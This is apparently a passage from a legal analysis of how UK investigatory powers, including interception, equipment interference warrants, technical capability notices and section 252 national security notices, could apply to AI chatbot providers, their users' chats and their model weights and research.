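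Location could also be an obstacle. Under section 4(8), interception takes place in the UK only if someone in the UK does the act that makes the content available. If a company copies a chat on a server in Iowa, the interception probably takes place in America. Apple argues that the notice power does not cover interception outside the UK, so its trial in 2027 could matter a lot to chatbot companies whose servers are mostly abroad.

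### Which records are communications data

The police can obtain communications data without a warrant, so it matters which chatbot data counts as communications data. The Home Office divides communications data into entity data, which describes a person or thing, and events data, which records something that happened at a particular time. Its published examples do not include chatbots, but they suggest the following answers.

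| Record | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name and email address required to open an account | Entity data | The user needs to supply them to get the service |
| Card details for a paid subscription | Entity data | The payment is for the service itself |
| Time and internet address of each login | Events data | They record use of the service at a particular time |
| Length of a session and amount of data sent | Events data | The same |
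| Prompts, replies and uploaded files | Content | They carry the meaning of the communication |
| Title of a saved chat | Content | It is like the subject line of an email |
| Optional details about the user's interests | Not communications data | The service works without them |
| A safety filter's label, such as "self-harm" | Probably not communications data | It reveals what the user was discussing |

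Investigators can work through the questions in the Home Office's flow chart, *Annex B* (2025). Suppose the detectives want to know when their suspect used the chatbot on the day of the kidnapping. The data is about a person and helps to identify or describe that person. It also records an activity at a specific time, so it is events data. When the purpose is to investigate crime, events data is available only for serious crime, while entity data is available for any crime. Kidnapping qualifies as serious crime, but so do many lesser offences, because the flow chart includes any offence for which an adult could receive 12 months in prison and any crime in which sending a communication is an integral part.

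The government can issue a retention notice requiring an operator to keep communications data for up to 12 months, and the notice may also require the operator to generate data. The Home Office considers size when choosing which operators should receive a notice, but it may also approach a small, fast-growing operator in anticipation of future needs, and a number of AI start-ups would fit that description.

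### What AI companies publish about data requests

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic publish regular figures on government requests for user data. Google and Microsoft break theirs down by country, which gives some idea of British demand. But Google's figures combine its services, so a reader cannot tell how many British requests concerned Gemini and how many Gmail. OpenAI separates requests for account information from requests for content, which corresponds roughly to the British distinction between communications data and interception.

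These reports help in judging how often governments ask a company for data, and therefore whether it is the kind of repeat recipient to which the Home Office expects to give notices. They do not reveal whether the company has received a notice, because the duty of secrecy means its report would look the same either way.

### Chats in sealed hardware

Some companies have built systems meant to stop even their own staff from reading what users send to an AI model. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. In 2025 Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute. Google first used its system for features on Pixel phones rather than for Gemini chats in general.

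The details differ, but the basic method is similar. Before sending a prompt, the user's device requests proof of which software the server is running, and the server returns a cryptographic signature that depends on a key protected by its hardware. If the proof matches the software the device is supposed to trust, the device encrypts the prompt so that only approved machines can decrypt it. The machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model, sends back an encrypted response and deletes the text. Apple also publishes its server software so that outside researchers can inspect it.

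A server that runs a model has to read the prompt, unlike a server that only stores files under Advanced Data Protection. The readable text exists briefly on a machine that the company owns and that runs the company's software.

The Home Office could therefore ask for software that copies one named user's chats while they are decrypted on the machine, and argue that this does not require the company to break any encryption. The Schedule 1 obligations to be able to intercept, and to develop the systems for it, are not limited by the words "where reasonably practicable", as the obligation to remove electronic protection is. The company would answer that copying the text inside the machine has the same effect as removing the protection, so the same limit should apply. It could also argue that the change was disproportionate or not technically feasible.

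Even if the Home Office won that argument, it could get only future chats, since the machine would have deleted the old ones. It might also get some communications data, such as the account's registration details, unless the system was designed so that the company did not know which user sent a prompt. In that case the Home Office might consider a retention notice requiring the company to generate the missing records.

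Complying would still be difficult in practice, because users' devices will not send prompts to a server whose software they cannot verify. In a system like Apple's, the company would have to publish the altered software before devices would accept it. A researcher might then find the code that copies chats, which would conflict with the company's duty to keep its surveillance work secret. The company could instead update the devices to skip the check, but everyone whose device received the update would lose the protection. It might find it simplest, as Apple did with Advanced Data Protection, to stop offering the feature in Britain.

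## Whether the powers reach model weights and research

The argument that a technical capability notice could help the government obtain a developer's weights, code or research notes has four steps:

1. The developer is a telecommunications operator, as a company with a public chatbot in Britain very probably is.
2. An equipment interference warrant can authorise an agency to obtain "any other information" from a computer, and a file of weights is information.
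3. An operator that receives a copy of the warrant must help the agency carry it out.
4. A notice can require the operator to be able to give that help, and to be able to remove its own encryption.

If every step of this argument holds, a minister could give a developer a notice, issue a warrant and receive the weights. The wording of the Act supports most of the argument, but it gives the least support to the claim that a company has to help an agency take the company's own secrets.

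### What a warrant can obtain

Under section 99 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a targeted equipment interference warrant authorises an agency to interfere with equipment to obtain communications, equipment data or "any other information". Part 5 does not define "information". Stored weights are files on a server's drives, so they fit the ordinary meaning of the word, as do source code and research notes.

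A developer could argue that "other information" covers only things similar to communications and equipment data, because courts sometimes read general words at the end of a list this way. But section 99 also refers to information, other than a communication or equipment data, "which is not private information". Parliament therefore expected agencies to obtain material that was neither a message nor a detail of someone's private life. The Home Office's *Equipment Interference Code of Practice* (2025) gives the example of a publicly distributed electronic magazine attached to an email.

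Weights might count as equipment data. That term includes systems data, which the code defines as any data that "enables or facilitates" the functioning of a system or service, and a chatbot cannot function without its weights. However, the code's examples are things like router settings, software versions and usernames, and a court might hesitate to treat a whole AI model as the same kind of data. The classification makes little difference for a targeted equipment interference warrant, which can cover every kind of information.

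Suppose an employee copies a developer's weights onto a home server and offers them to a foreign government, and MI5 finds them under a warrant for the employee's equipment. It would be hard to argue that the warrant could not cover the weights. The developer's own copy is a harder case because of who holds it and why the government wants it.

The purpose of the interference must be to obtain information, so a Part 5 warrant could not authorise an agency to delete a model or sabotage its weights. The code gives the example of an agency that disables a security camera and happens to obtain some footage in the process. The agency needs a different authorisation because obtaining the footage was not its purpose.

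It is less clear whether an agency could use a warrant to log in and query an unreleased model. The answers would be information, but the model would generate them only when the agency queried it. "Obtaining" more naturally describes copying information that already exists or, under section 99, monitoring and recording what people do.

### Grounds and targets

A minister can issue a warrant to an intelligence service on three grounds: national security, preventing or detecting serious crime, and the economic well-being of the UK where that is also relevant to national security. (The code limits the second ground to serious crime "of violence", but the Act does not.)

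The economic ground would not allow the government to take a developer's methods to help British industry. The interference must be linked to national security, and the minister must also consider it necessary to obtain information about "the acts or intentions of persons outside the British Islands", meaning outside the UK, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man. Weights do not describe what anybody has done or intends to do. A memo about California managers' plans might qualify, but a note on how researchers in London train a model would not.

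The serious crime ground could apply if a developer's staff had deliberately built a model to commit fraud, since the weights would be evidence. For a law-abiding developer, the only realistic ground is national security, which Part 5 does not define. The government might argue, for example, that it needs to find out whether a model can hack into power stations.

Under section 101, a warrant may target, among other things, the equipment of a particular organisation or equipment in a particular location, so it could name a developer or describe a data centre. The code confirms that a warrant can focus on a company, in which case it does not have to name any employees. In one of the code's examples, an agency investigates an organisation suspected of sourcing material in a country under UN sanctions. In another, an agency hacks equipment at a military base to follow a hostile country's weapons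 research.

The military base example shows that the Home Office considers research a legitimate target for a warrant. But the research in that example threatens the UK, as does the organisation's trade in the sanctions example. Neither target is much like a law-abiding company that has something the government would find useful.

A target does not have to be a suspect, though. The code also describes an agency that hacks the device of a suspect's associate to locate the suspect, even though the associate is of no interest in their own right. The agency has to justify this as an intended intrusion on the associate and consider less intrusive ways of finding the suspect.

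Section 101 also covers equipment used to test or develop hacking capabilities. Read literally, this could include a server on which a developer measures how well its model hacks. However, the code discusses such warrants in terms of the authorities' own exercises, so the section is probably not meant to cover a developer's safety tests.

### Necessity and proportionality

The minister must consider that the warrant is necessary on one of these grounds and that the conduct it authorises is proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner then reviews both conclusions. The application must describe the information the agency wants and how it would help, and the agency must make reasonable efforts to include facts that weaken its case. A warrant normally lasts six months, and the minister can renew it with a Commissioner's approval.

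Under the code, an interference is not proportionate if the agency could reasonably get the material by less intrusive means. The AI Security Institute already tests models by agreement with their developers. If the government wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the institute's testers can put questions to it without holding a copy. The case for taking the weights would be stronger if the developer refused testing, or if the question required examining the weights, such as whether an insider had planted a hidden instruction. Even then, the government could first ask to examine the weights on the developer's premises.

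Proportionality also covers property. According to the code, equipment interference may engage the right to peaceful enjoyment of possessions under the European Convention on Human Rights. The code mentions only equipment, but the European Court of Human Rights has also treated intellectual property as a possession. Much of the value of a developer's weights comes from nobody else having them, and an agency's copy gives foreign spies another place to steal them from, though the government could argue that the developer still has its weights.

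As long as developers cooperate with testing, a minister would struggle to justify a warrant for a full set of weights. But the Judicial Commissioner would ask only whether the minister could reasonably have concluded that the warrant was justified, and judges usually give ministers wide discretion on national security.

### What the government could do with a copy

Sections 111 to 114 of the Act give extra protection to the communications and private information of MPs, legally privileged material, confidential journalistic material and journalists' sources, but not to trade secrets.

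A developer would have to rely on the general safeguards in section 129. These limit how many people see the material, how much of it they see and how many copies they make, all to the minimum necessary for authorised purposes. The agency must store every copy securely and destroy it when there is no longer a reason to keep it. Giving the weights to a British competitor to help it catch up would not be an authorised purpose.

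However, the authorised purposes are broad. They include any of the grounds on which the minister could have issued the warrant, and "the functions of any person under any enactment". Under the code, an agency may also use material for a new purpose if that is lawful, necessary and proportionate. An agency that took a model to study its hacking ability could therefore probably keep running it for other national security work if it could justify doing so.

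The safeguards also suit intelligence reports better than software. Under section 129(11), a duplicate counts as a "copy" only if it identifies the material as having been obtained under a warrant. A file of model weights would normally carry no such label, so on a literal reading an unmarked duplicate might escape the rules on copying and destruction. A court would probably resist that reading, because it would defeat the purpose of the section.

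An agency can also share the material with a foreign government. Section 130 requires similar safeguards abroad only to the extent "(if any)" that the minister considers appropriate.

### Whether the company has to help

A minister addresses an equipment interference warrant to the head of the agency that applied for it. The agency can carry out the warrant alone or serve a copy on anyone, in Britain or abroad, who may be able to help. Only telecommunications operators have a duty to comply. Under section 128, they must take every reasonably practicable step that the agency tells them to take.

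The intelligence services and Defence Intelligence can impose this duty through any warrant a minister issues to them. Among law enforcement bodies, only the National Crime Agency, HM Revenue and Customs, the Metropolitan Police and the Scottish and Northern Irish police can do so, and a minister must first approve the steps. Section 128 has no exemption for small operators, so an operator too small to receive a notice with equipment interference obligations must still help with a warrant.

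A notice affects what counts as reasonably practicable. Suppose a developer lets data leave the machines that hold its weights at no more than 250 kilobytes a second. Copying a two-terabyte model would take about three months. If the agency wanted the copy within a week, the developer could say that this was not practicable without rebuilding its security system. But if an earlier notice had required a faster route and the developer had never built it, section 128(6) would rule out that excuse, because it treats as practicable every step that would have been practicable if the developer had obeyed the notice.

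Under Schedule 3 to *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*, such a notice could require the operator to be able to obtain and disclose "other information" and to remove its own encryption. Encryption would be a much smaller obstacle here than in the Apple case, because a developer that encrypts its stored weights against theft still has the keys, which it needs to run the model.

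Schedule 3 cannot extend a warrant beyond what Part 5 allows. So if a warrant does not oblige a developer to hand over its own secrets, a notice cannot require the developer to prepare to do so.

### Helper or target

The developer's main objection is that the Act treats an operator as a helper in inquiries about other people, not as a source of its own trade secrets. In the ordinary case, a phone company helps MI5 get into a suspect's phone. Part 5 uses the words "assist" and "assistance", and the code describes typical help as providing infrastructure or explaining equipment's technical specification.

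Parliament put this duty on telecommunications operators because they carry and store other people's communications. That is no reason to give the government better access to operators' inventions than to those of other companies. A drug company may be an operator because patients can message it through its website. It would be strange if that feature required the company to help an agency copy its unpublished drug formulas, while a rival without the feature had no such duty.

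The procedure also makes little sense if the company asked to help is the warrant's target. Agencies normally hack a target in secret, but here they would serve the warrant on the target and ask for its cooperation. The minister must consider the number of users before giving a notice, but that number has little to do with taking the company's research. The government's contribution to the cost of complying would not compensate the company for a trade secret that had lost its value. The law gives trade secrets no special protection, perhaps because nobody in Parliament expected agencies to use operators' help to take them.

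It is not clear that a company "interferes" with equipment when it copies a file from its own server. Most of the code's examples involve officials getting into a device without the owner's knowledge. A demand that a company send its own file is closer to a court order to produce documents.

The developer could also argue, as Apple can, that such a serious interference needs clear wording in the Act. In 2021 the High Court held that broad wording in a 1994 law on property warrants did not authorise general warrants for hacking. A developer would say that "any other information" is also too broad to make a company hand over its most valuable asset.

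The government answers that the Act contains none of these limits. Section 101 allows a warrant against any organisation, with no exception for operators. Section 126 allows the agency to serve a copy on "any person" it thinks may be able to help, which can include the owner of the equipment. The operator must then take "all steps" that the agency notifies. The government also argues that, because Parliament expressly protected lawyers' and journalists' material, a court should not add a protection for trade secrets. The code's examples of equipment interference include using someone's login details to reach data on a computer. So even if a company would not be interfering with equipment by copying its own file, the agency could require the company to provide a login and then make the copy.

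This reply is convincing about the warrant but less so about compulsory help. Nothing in Part 5 prevents a minister from authorising GCHQ to hack a developer, if the warrant is necessary and proportionate. GCHQ would then not need a notice or the developer's cooperation. Requiring the developer to help copy its own secrets stretches the meaning of "assistance", and a court could reasonably decide either way. British law therefore gives clearer authority for secretly hacking a developer than for ordering it to hand over its weights.

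The helper objection is much weaker when a developer keeps its weights on servers rented from a cloud company. The cloud company is an operator, and because the warrant concerns its customer, it is a helper in the ordinary sense. A notice could require it to be able to copy what the developer stores, though not to remove the developer's encryption. But the weights have to be readable in the chips' memory while the model runs, so the agency could ask for a copy from there, unless the hardware was built to prevent the cloud company from reading that memory. A developer that relies on the helper objection is therefore safer keeping its weights on its own machines.

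### Bulk warrants

Schedule 3 also supports bulk equipment interference warrants, which let the intelligence services collect data from many devices and then select what to examine. These warrants are poorly suited to obtaining weights, because their main purpose must be to obtain communications, equipment data or other information relating to individuals outside the British Islands, and a model is not information about an individual.

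The code reserves bulk warrants for cases where an agency cannot identify the right equipment in advance. Its example is a terrorist cell in the Middle East whose members are mostly unknown. The agency collects technical data from a large number of devices in the area and narrows it down with repeated searches. An agency that wants a developer's weights already knows whose servers to look at, so it would need a targeted warrant.

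### Weights in transit

Developers copy weights over networks, for example when they start to serve a new model from several data centres. The Act's definition of a communication includes "data of any description", so a transfer of weights from a server in Iowa to one in Hertfordshire is a communication, even though no person reads it.

An equipment interference warrant cannot authorise an agency to capture the weights in transit. Under section 99(6), such a warrant can cover conduct that would otherwise be unlawful interception only if the communications are stored. The agency would need an interception warrant under Part 2, or a combined warrant that includes one.

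Interception concerns content, which the *Notices regime code of practice* describes as the part of a communication that "conveys substance or meaning". It is debatable whether model weights, which are billions of numbers, do this. If weights are systems data, the Act expressly excludes them from content. But an interception warrant can also authorise an agency to obtain secondary data, which includes systems data that forms part of a communication. The warrant could therefore cover the weights whether they are content or systems data.

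A notice would do little to help an agency intercept model weights during a company's internal transfer. Schedule 1 sets the required interception capacity as a fraction of a service's UK users, and an internal transfer has no users. The agency would also need to capture nearly all of the model, because one with large gaps would not work properly, and a two-terabyte model takes less than half an hour to send at ten gigabits a second. The developer could tell the agency when to expect a transfer, but if it has to cooperate anyway, it could more easily copy the file from a server.

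Interception would be more useful to an agency working without the developer's knowledge. That agency would have no use for a notice to the developer and would have to get past any encryption on the connection without the developer's help.

### Research in emails and documents

A developer's unpublished research is usually spread across emails, chat messages, shared documents and code. An email on a server is a stored communication, so an agency can obtain it under an interception warrant or an equipment interference warrant. A private document that nobody has sent fits better under "other information", for which an equipment interference warrant is the safer choice.

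Suppose MI5 suspects a researcher of passing secrets to a foreign state and wants the researcher's work emails. The employer runs the email system and would be helping to investigate someone else, as the Act intends. MI5 would inevitably see some of the company's research, and would have to limit copying and destroy what it did not need. If MI5's real aim were to get the research, the helper objection would apply again, because the researcher would be only a route to the company's secrets. The company might not be able to tell which aim MI5 had, because MI5 is allowed to serve it with only part of the warrant.

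Research is best protected in a letter to the company's lawyers. If an agency seeks legally privileged material, section 112 requires "exceptional and compelling circumstances", and the economic ground is never enough. A memo asking a lawyer whether to patent a training method would normally be privileged, but the researcher's own notes on the method would not become privileged just because the company later sent them to a lawyer.

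### Three cases

The table assumes that the developer is a telecommunications operator and that any warrant is necessary and proportionate. Necessity and proportionality would often be the hardest requirements to establish.

| What the government wants | Notice alone | Warrant alone | Notice with a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on a server in England | No | Yes, if the agency can get in by itself; the duty to help is disputed | Arguably |
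| Weights abroad that London staff can reach | No | The same, with more legal and practical obstacles | Arguably on paper, doubtful in practice |
| An unpublished training method in a London researcher's files | No | Yes, if the agency can get in by itself; the duty to help is disputed | The notice would add little |

A notice alone obtains nothing in any of the three cases, because it only requires the company to be able to help.

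Suppose a developer with a popular chatbot runs its newest model on its own servers in Hertfordshire. The Home Office has already given it a notice to help with hacking suspects' accounts. The notice requires the developer to be able to obtain "other information" from its servers and disclose it. GCHQ then comes to believe that the model could disable the electricity grid, and the developer refuses to allow tests. The minister issues a warrant for the equipment in that data centre, a Judicial Commissioner approves it, and GCHQ serves a copy on the developer with instructions to copy the weights.

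Section 128, read literally, requires the developer to obey. If the developer refused, the minister could ask a court for an injunction, and the court would have to decide whether "assistance" includes handing over the developer's own property. The refusal to allow tests would strengthen the government's case on proportionality, but it would not settle what "assistance" means.

The minister would have more difficulty if the developer had no notice yet, because the Home Office expects to reserve notices for repeated demands, and a demand for weights would be very unusual. The government could argue for a permanent system by saying that it would want a new copy of the weights each time the developer released a model, but this would also make the demand look much less proportionate. The greater risk to a developer is probably a notice issued because of its users' data but worded broadly enough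 to cover its weights.

**Weights abroad that London staff can reach.** Suppose the same weights are in Iowa and engineers in King's Cross work with them remotely. A warrant can cover equipment abroad, and the code gives the example of an intelligence service in the UK installing software on a device overseas. But a British warrant makes the conduct lawful only under British law. A Judicial Commissioner will also consider whether the agency has followed the "Host Nation Authority process", which presumably concerns the consent of the country where the equipment is.

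Section 128 does not allow the agency to order an engineer in London to download the weights, because the duty is on the telecommunications operator, and an engineer is not one. The agency would have to serve the company that controls the servers. That company may be American, and the section provides for court enforcement only against a person in the UK.

If a British subsidiary is also an operator, the agency could serve that company instead. The subsidiary would have to do only what is reasonably practicable for it. If its staff can run the model but cannot download it, the subsidiary has no practicable way to supply a copy. A notice could require it to gain that ability, but it would probably need its parent's agreement to change the access controls. An agency could make more use of the staff's access by hacking their accounts, but even that might only let it use the model.

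Suppose a London researcher at a company like DeepMind has found a much cheaper way to train models and described it in an unpublished document on a work laptop. The file is small, and the agency needs no special system to copy it. According to the code, the simplest forms of equipment interference include downloading data from an unattended mobile device. If the agency asked the company instead, an ordinary IT department could find the document in minutes, so the company could hardly claim that helping was impracticable, though it could still raise the helper objection.

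A notice would therefore be largely unnecessary. If the company's only telecommunications system were an internal network, the 10,000-person threshold would probably rule out a notice.

The main obstacle is establishing a legal ground for the warrant. A cheaper way to train models is commercially valuable, but the economic ground does not cover information about what a researcher is doing in London. The minister would have to explain why national security required the warrant and why the government could not ask the company for a briefing instead.

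The document might also be of limited use without the researcher who wrote it, and Part 5 does not allow an agency to make the researcher explain anything. Section 99 does allow an agency to monitor and record a person's activities through their equipment. A warrant could therefore authorise it to listen to the researcher explaining the method to colleagues on a video call, though it would also need an interception warrant for the call itself.

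## National security notices and other British powers

A technical capability notice prepares a company to help with warrants, so it is poorly suited to obtaining the company's own technology. A national security notice is not tied to warrants. Under section 252 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can use one to order a telecommunications operator to take "such specified steps" as the minister considers necessary in the interests of national security. No regulations limit what those steps can be, and small operators are not exempt.

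For example, a notice under section 252 can require an operator to make it easier for an intelligence service to do something under another Act, or to help deal with an emergency, such as a war or an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare. It can also require the operator to provide services or facilities that help an intelligence service work "more securely or more effectively".

The *Notices regime code of practice* describes modest uses, none of which involves AI. For example, an operator might have to send an agency's communications by a safer route, or keep a pool of trusted staff to maintain a sensitive service. The Home Office declines to give a full list because publishing one would harm the agencies' work and because technology changes.

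### Limits on a national security notice

A national security notice under section 252 follows the same rules as a technical capability notice on Judicial Commissioner approval, two-year expiry and review, but section 252 is narrower in other ways.

The recipient of a national security notice must be a telecommunications operator "in the United Kingdom". The Act allows a minister to give a technical capability notice to a company abroad, but it has no such provision for national security notices. Google LLC, the American company that probably provides Gemini to British users, has a London office, and the Home Office could argue that this puts it in the UK. But section 255 provides for delivering a technical capability notice to a person "outside the United Kingdom" at that person's principal office in the UK, so a company can evidently have a British office and still be outside the UK. DeepMind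 Technologies Limited is certainly in the UK, but it may not be an operator. A British company that ran its own popular chatbot could not argue that it was outside the UK or that it was not an operator.

The minister cannot give a notice whose main purpose is to make the operator do something that requires a warrant or authorisation under the surveillance laws. The government could not, for example, use a notice instead of an interception warrant to read a suspect's chats. If only one step in a larger task needs a warrant, the notice can include that step once the warrant is in place. Officials who apply for a notice must explain why no other power in those laws would achieve the same result, and assess the risk to the security of the operator's systems.

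It is less clear whether the steps must concern the operator's telecommunications service. Under section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984, which section 252 replaced, a network provider had to obey a direction even if it related to the company "in a capacity other than as the provider of such a network". Parliament did not repeat those words in 2016. A developer could therefore argue that a notice can cover its chatbot but not its research. The code supports this argument, as it states that every notice will specify the services or systems it covers. The government would reply that section 252 refers to "any conduct" and contains no such restriction.

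Under section 252, anything a notice requires is "lawful for all purposes". Suppose a developer has promised a publisher that nobody outside the company will use a model trained on the publisher's archive. If a notice required the developer to let GCHQ use the model, the publisher could not successfully sue in a British court for breach of that promise. Section 252 would not bind an American court.

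### A working model for GCHQ

Suppose a British company has a chatbot with several million users. GCHQ wants to use the model behind it to translate intercepted messages and look for flaws in a hostile state's software. The company's terms of use forbid surveillance, and it refuses to sell GCHQ access. The minister proposes a notice requiring the company to run a separate copy of the service for GCHQ, with vetted staff and no record of GCHQ's prompts.

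This demand fits section 252 well. The company would be providing a service that helps an intelligence service work more effectively, and the vetted staff would resemble the code's pool of trusted staff. A company does not need a warrant to let a customer use its product, so the rule about the notice's main purpose would not stop the minister from giving the notice. GCHQ would still need lawful authority to intercept the messages it put into the model.

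The company's best argument would be that the demand was unnecessary. If GCHQ could buy a similar model from a willing competitor, the minister would struggle to explain why national security required this one. The argument would fail if the company's model could do something important that no other available model could. The company could also argue that the demand was disproportionate if meeting it took up chips needed for paying customers. On both points, a Judicial Commissioner would probably defer to a reasonable decision by the minister.

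Access to an unreleased model would be harder to justify, because the model would not yet be part of any service to the public. If the company planned to add it to the chatbot next month, the government could argue that the notice still concerned the chatbot service. A model that existed only for an experiment would have a much weaker connection to that service.

GCHQ might also want the model to stop refusing certain requests. Chatbot developers train their models to refuse requests such as writing software for breaking into computers, and a model that refused would be of little use for some of GCHQ's work. "Specified steps" is broad enough to include switching off a filter, and probably retraining the model. But retraining could take weeks of skilled work and leave the company with a more dangerous model to guard, so the minister would need a stronger case for it. The company would have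 the duty to comply, but section 252 would not prevent its researchers from resigning.

The government might instead want to stop a developer from doing something, such as releasing a model that could help people build weapons. According to the code, a notice may ask an operator "to refrain from doing something they might otherwise do". The Act gives this less support, because section 252 mentions only taking steps, whereas section 94 expressly covered directions "to do, or not to do, a particular thing". A developer could reasonably argue that Parliament left out the power to forbid, although a court might accept a short delay as part of a notice that mainly required something else.

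### A copy of the weights

Suppose GCHQ asks the same company for the weights so that it can run the model on its own computers. Prompts can reveal whom an agency is investigating and what it already knows, so GCHQ would work "more securely" if its prompts never left its building.

Copying a file is plainly a "step" under section 252. The company would object that a copy of its weights is neither a service nor a facility. That is a fair reading of the example in the section, but the list of examples is not exhaustive.

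The rule about the notice's main purpose is a more serious obstacle. GCHQ would normally need a warrant to take the weights from the company's servers, and the code forbids using a notice as an alternative to a warrant. However, section 252 prohibits requiring the operator to do something "for which a warrant or authorisation" is required, and the operator does not need a warrant to copy its own weights and send them to GCHQ. Read literally, section 252 would not prevent the demand.

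That reading would largely defeat the rule. Parliament wrote detailed safeguards for hacking in Part 5 of the Act, and a minister could avoid many of them by ordering a company to hand over what the agency would otherwise have to obtain by hacking. A court might well consider why the government wanted the model. If GCHQ wanted to use it as a tool, the notice would look like a demand for a service, but if GCHQ wanted to examine the weights to learn how the company built it, the purpose would be to obtain information, which is what equipment interference warrants are for.

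The company could also offer to install a locked machine at GCHQ that ran the model without letting anyone extract the weights. GCHQ's prompts would stay in its own building, and the company would keep control of the weights, its most valuable asset. Such an offer would make a demand for an unrestricted copy hard to defend as proportionate.

A national security notice is therefore a better legal basis than a technical capability notice for demanding the use of a model, but it is an uncertain basis for demanding the weights.

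### The secret directions under section 94

Ministers used section 94 of the 1984 Act for bulk surveillance for 17 years before the public learned of it. When Parliament passed the section, Britain had no commercial mobile phone service, and phone companies' records were little more than customer details and bills. Section 94 let a minister give network providers directions "of a general character" in the interests of national security or foreign relations. Directions needed no judge's approval and had no expiry date. The minister had to lay a copy of each direction before Parliament unless disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or anyone's commercial interests.

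From 1998, Foreign Secretaries used the section to make companies send communications data to GCHQ in bulk. Home Secretaries did the same for MI5 from 2005, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016). Most of the data concerned people of no interest to the agencies. MI5 generally kept its data for a year, and about 5% of GCHQ's original intelligence reports relied at least partly on data obtained this way. The government admitted the practice in November 2015, when it published the draft of what became the Investigatory Powers Act.

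Privacy International challenged the directions, arguing that the general words of section 94 could not override the detailed rules on communications data that Parliament had made in 2000. The Tribunal disagreed, partly because the 2000 Act expressly preserved other powers, and held that the practice was lawful under domestic law. But it held that the practice had breached the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights until November 2015, because the public could not have foreseen this use of section 94 and independent oversight had been inadequate.

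A GCHQ witness wrongly told the Investigatory Powers Tribunal that the Foreign Secretary always decided which data companies should provide under GCHQ's directions, and that officials' role was "a purely formal one". The witness corrected this evidence after the judges asked for details, and was cross-examined in February 2018. In *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2018), the Tribunal found that many directions had covered all the communications data on a company's network and left GCHQ to choose what it wanted. GCHQ sometimes told companies its choice only orally, and some companies probably never saw the direction they were obeying.

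The judges called such a direction "a carte blanche" in form. They held that most of the relevant directions made between November 2001 and November 2012 were unlawful, because the Foreign Secretary had in effect handed his power to GCHQ. They also found that GCHQ had never gone beyond the data it had described to him. They did not cancel any of the directions, partly because the companies had no reason to doubt them, and they kept the companies' names secret.

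In October 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government could not make companies hand over such data indiscriminately, even for national security. The British government then accepted that section 94 had lacked clear rules, a time limit and binding independent review. In the last ruling on section 94, *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors* (2021), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal declared it incompatible with EU law. The section had already lapsed in February 2019 under the Investigatory Powers Act. The agencies now need a bulk acquisition warrant under Part 6 of that Act to collect this kind of data.

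In a dispute over section 252, the government could cite the 2016 judgment as evidence that courts will give full effect to broad national security powers. A developer would point out that section 94 contained no rule against using a direction in place of a warrant.

The 2018 judgment is more useful to developers. AI companies release new models so often that officials would be tempted to write a notice requiring "any model that GCHQ requests". Such a notice would repeat the fault of the old directions, because GCHQ, rather than the minister, would decide what the company had to provide. A notice covering each new model released through a named chatbot would probably be specific enough. The company could also check the notice's terms, since the Act requires the minister to give it the notice in writing.

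### Powers in other Acts

The government has several other statutory powers that could affect an AI developer, and none requires the developer to be a telecommunications operator.

| Power | What it could obtain | From whom | Who approves it | Is it secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security notice, section 252 | Use of a model; arguably its weights | A telecommunications operator in the UK | A minister, then a Judicial Commissioner | Yes |
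| Property warrant, section 5 of the 1994 Act | Whatever an agency can get by entering or interfering with the property | Any owner, but nobody has to help | A minister | Yes |
| Authorisation for acts abroad, section 7 of the 1994 Act | Whatever MI6 or GCHQ can get abroad | Anyone abroad, but nobody has to help | A minister | Yes |
| Decryption notice, Part III of the 2000 Act | A readable version of encrypted data, or sometimes the key | Anyone who has the key | Usually a judge, sometimes a minister | Only if the notice requires secrecy |
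| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Information about a deal and conditions on it | Mainly the parties to the deal | A minister | Partly; the government publishes notice of final orders |

**Property warrants.** Section 5 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* lets a minister authorise MI5, MI6 or GCHQ to enter or interfere with property. GCHQ used such warrants for hacking, which the government first admitted in February 2015. The minister must find the action proportionate and consider whether the agency could achieve its aim by other means, but no Judicial Commissioner has to approve the warrant. A warrant for the agencies' work on serious crime generally cannot cover property in Britain, so the main risk to a developer in London would be a warrant issued on national security grounds.

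Since 2018, agencies have needed an equipment interference warrant for most hacking with a British connection. Section 13 of the Investigatory Powers Act requires one when the purpose is to obtain communications, private information or equipment data. Model weights stored on a server are not obviously any of these. If a court decided they were not, GCHQ could use a section 5 warrant to copy them without a Judicial Commissioner's approval. GCHQ would still be safer getting an equipment interference warrant, since a developer's servers also hold other kinds of data.

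A section 5 warrant might also let GCHQ secretly log in and use an unreleased model. An equipment interference warrant is a doubtful basis for this, because its purpose must be to obtain information. Section 5 covers interference with property more generally, and the 2016 Act added the words "make use of" to GCHQ's statutory functions concerning equipment. But if the agency needed the model's answers for an investigation, a court might decide that GCHQ was obtaining information and should have followed Part 5 of the 2016 Act.

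The developer does not have to help with a section 5 warrant, but a national security notice can require an operator to facilitate what an intelligence service does under another Act. GCHQ could get a section 5 warrant to copy the weights, and the minister could give the developer a notice to unlock the server room and switch off the alarm. The developer would object that the main purpose of the notice was to do something that needs a warrant. The government would answer that only the copying needs a warrant, because the developer can open its own door without one. This argument for compulsory help is stronger than the one under Part 5, because "facilitating" an agency's action does not suggest that the action must concern somebody else's property. The Judicial Commissioner would approve only the notice, although it would be hard to judge whether the notice was necessary without considering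 the warrant.

**Acts abroad.** Under section 7 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, a minister can give an authorisation that removes a person's criminal and civil liability in the UK for an act outside the British Islands. IPCO's *Annual Report 2017* says that MI6 and GCHQ use these authorisations for specific acts or a range of activities, such as supporting covert operations. An authorisation could cover an MI6 officer who persuaded an engineer in California to copy a model. It would protect the officer only from British law, and the engineer would have no duty to cooperate. Section 7 also covers some acts done in Britain that affect computers abroad, but section 13 of the Investigatory Powers Act could still require GCHQ to get an equipment interference warrant.

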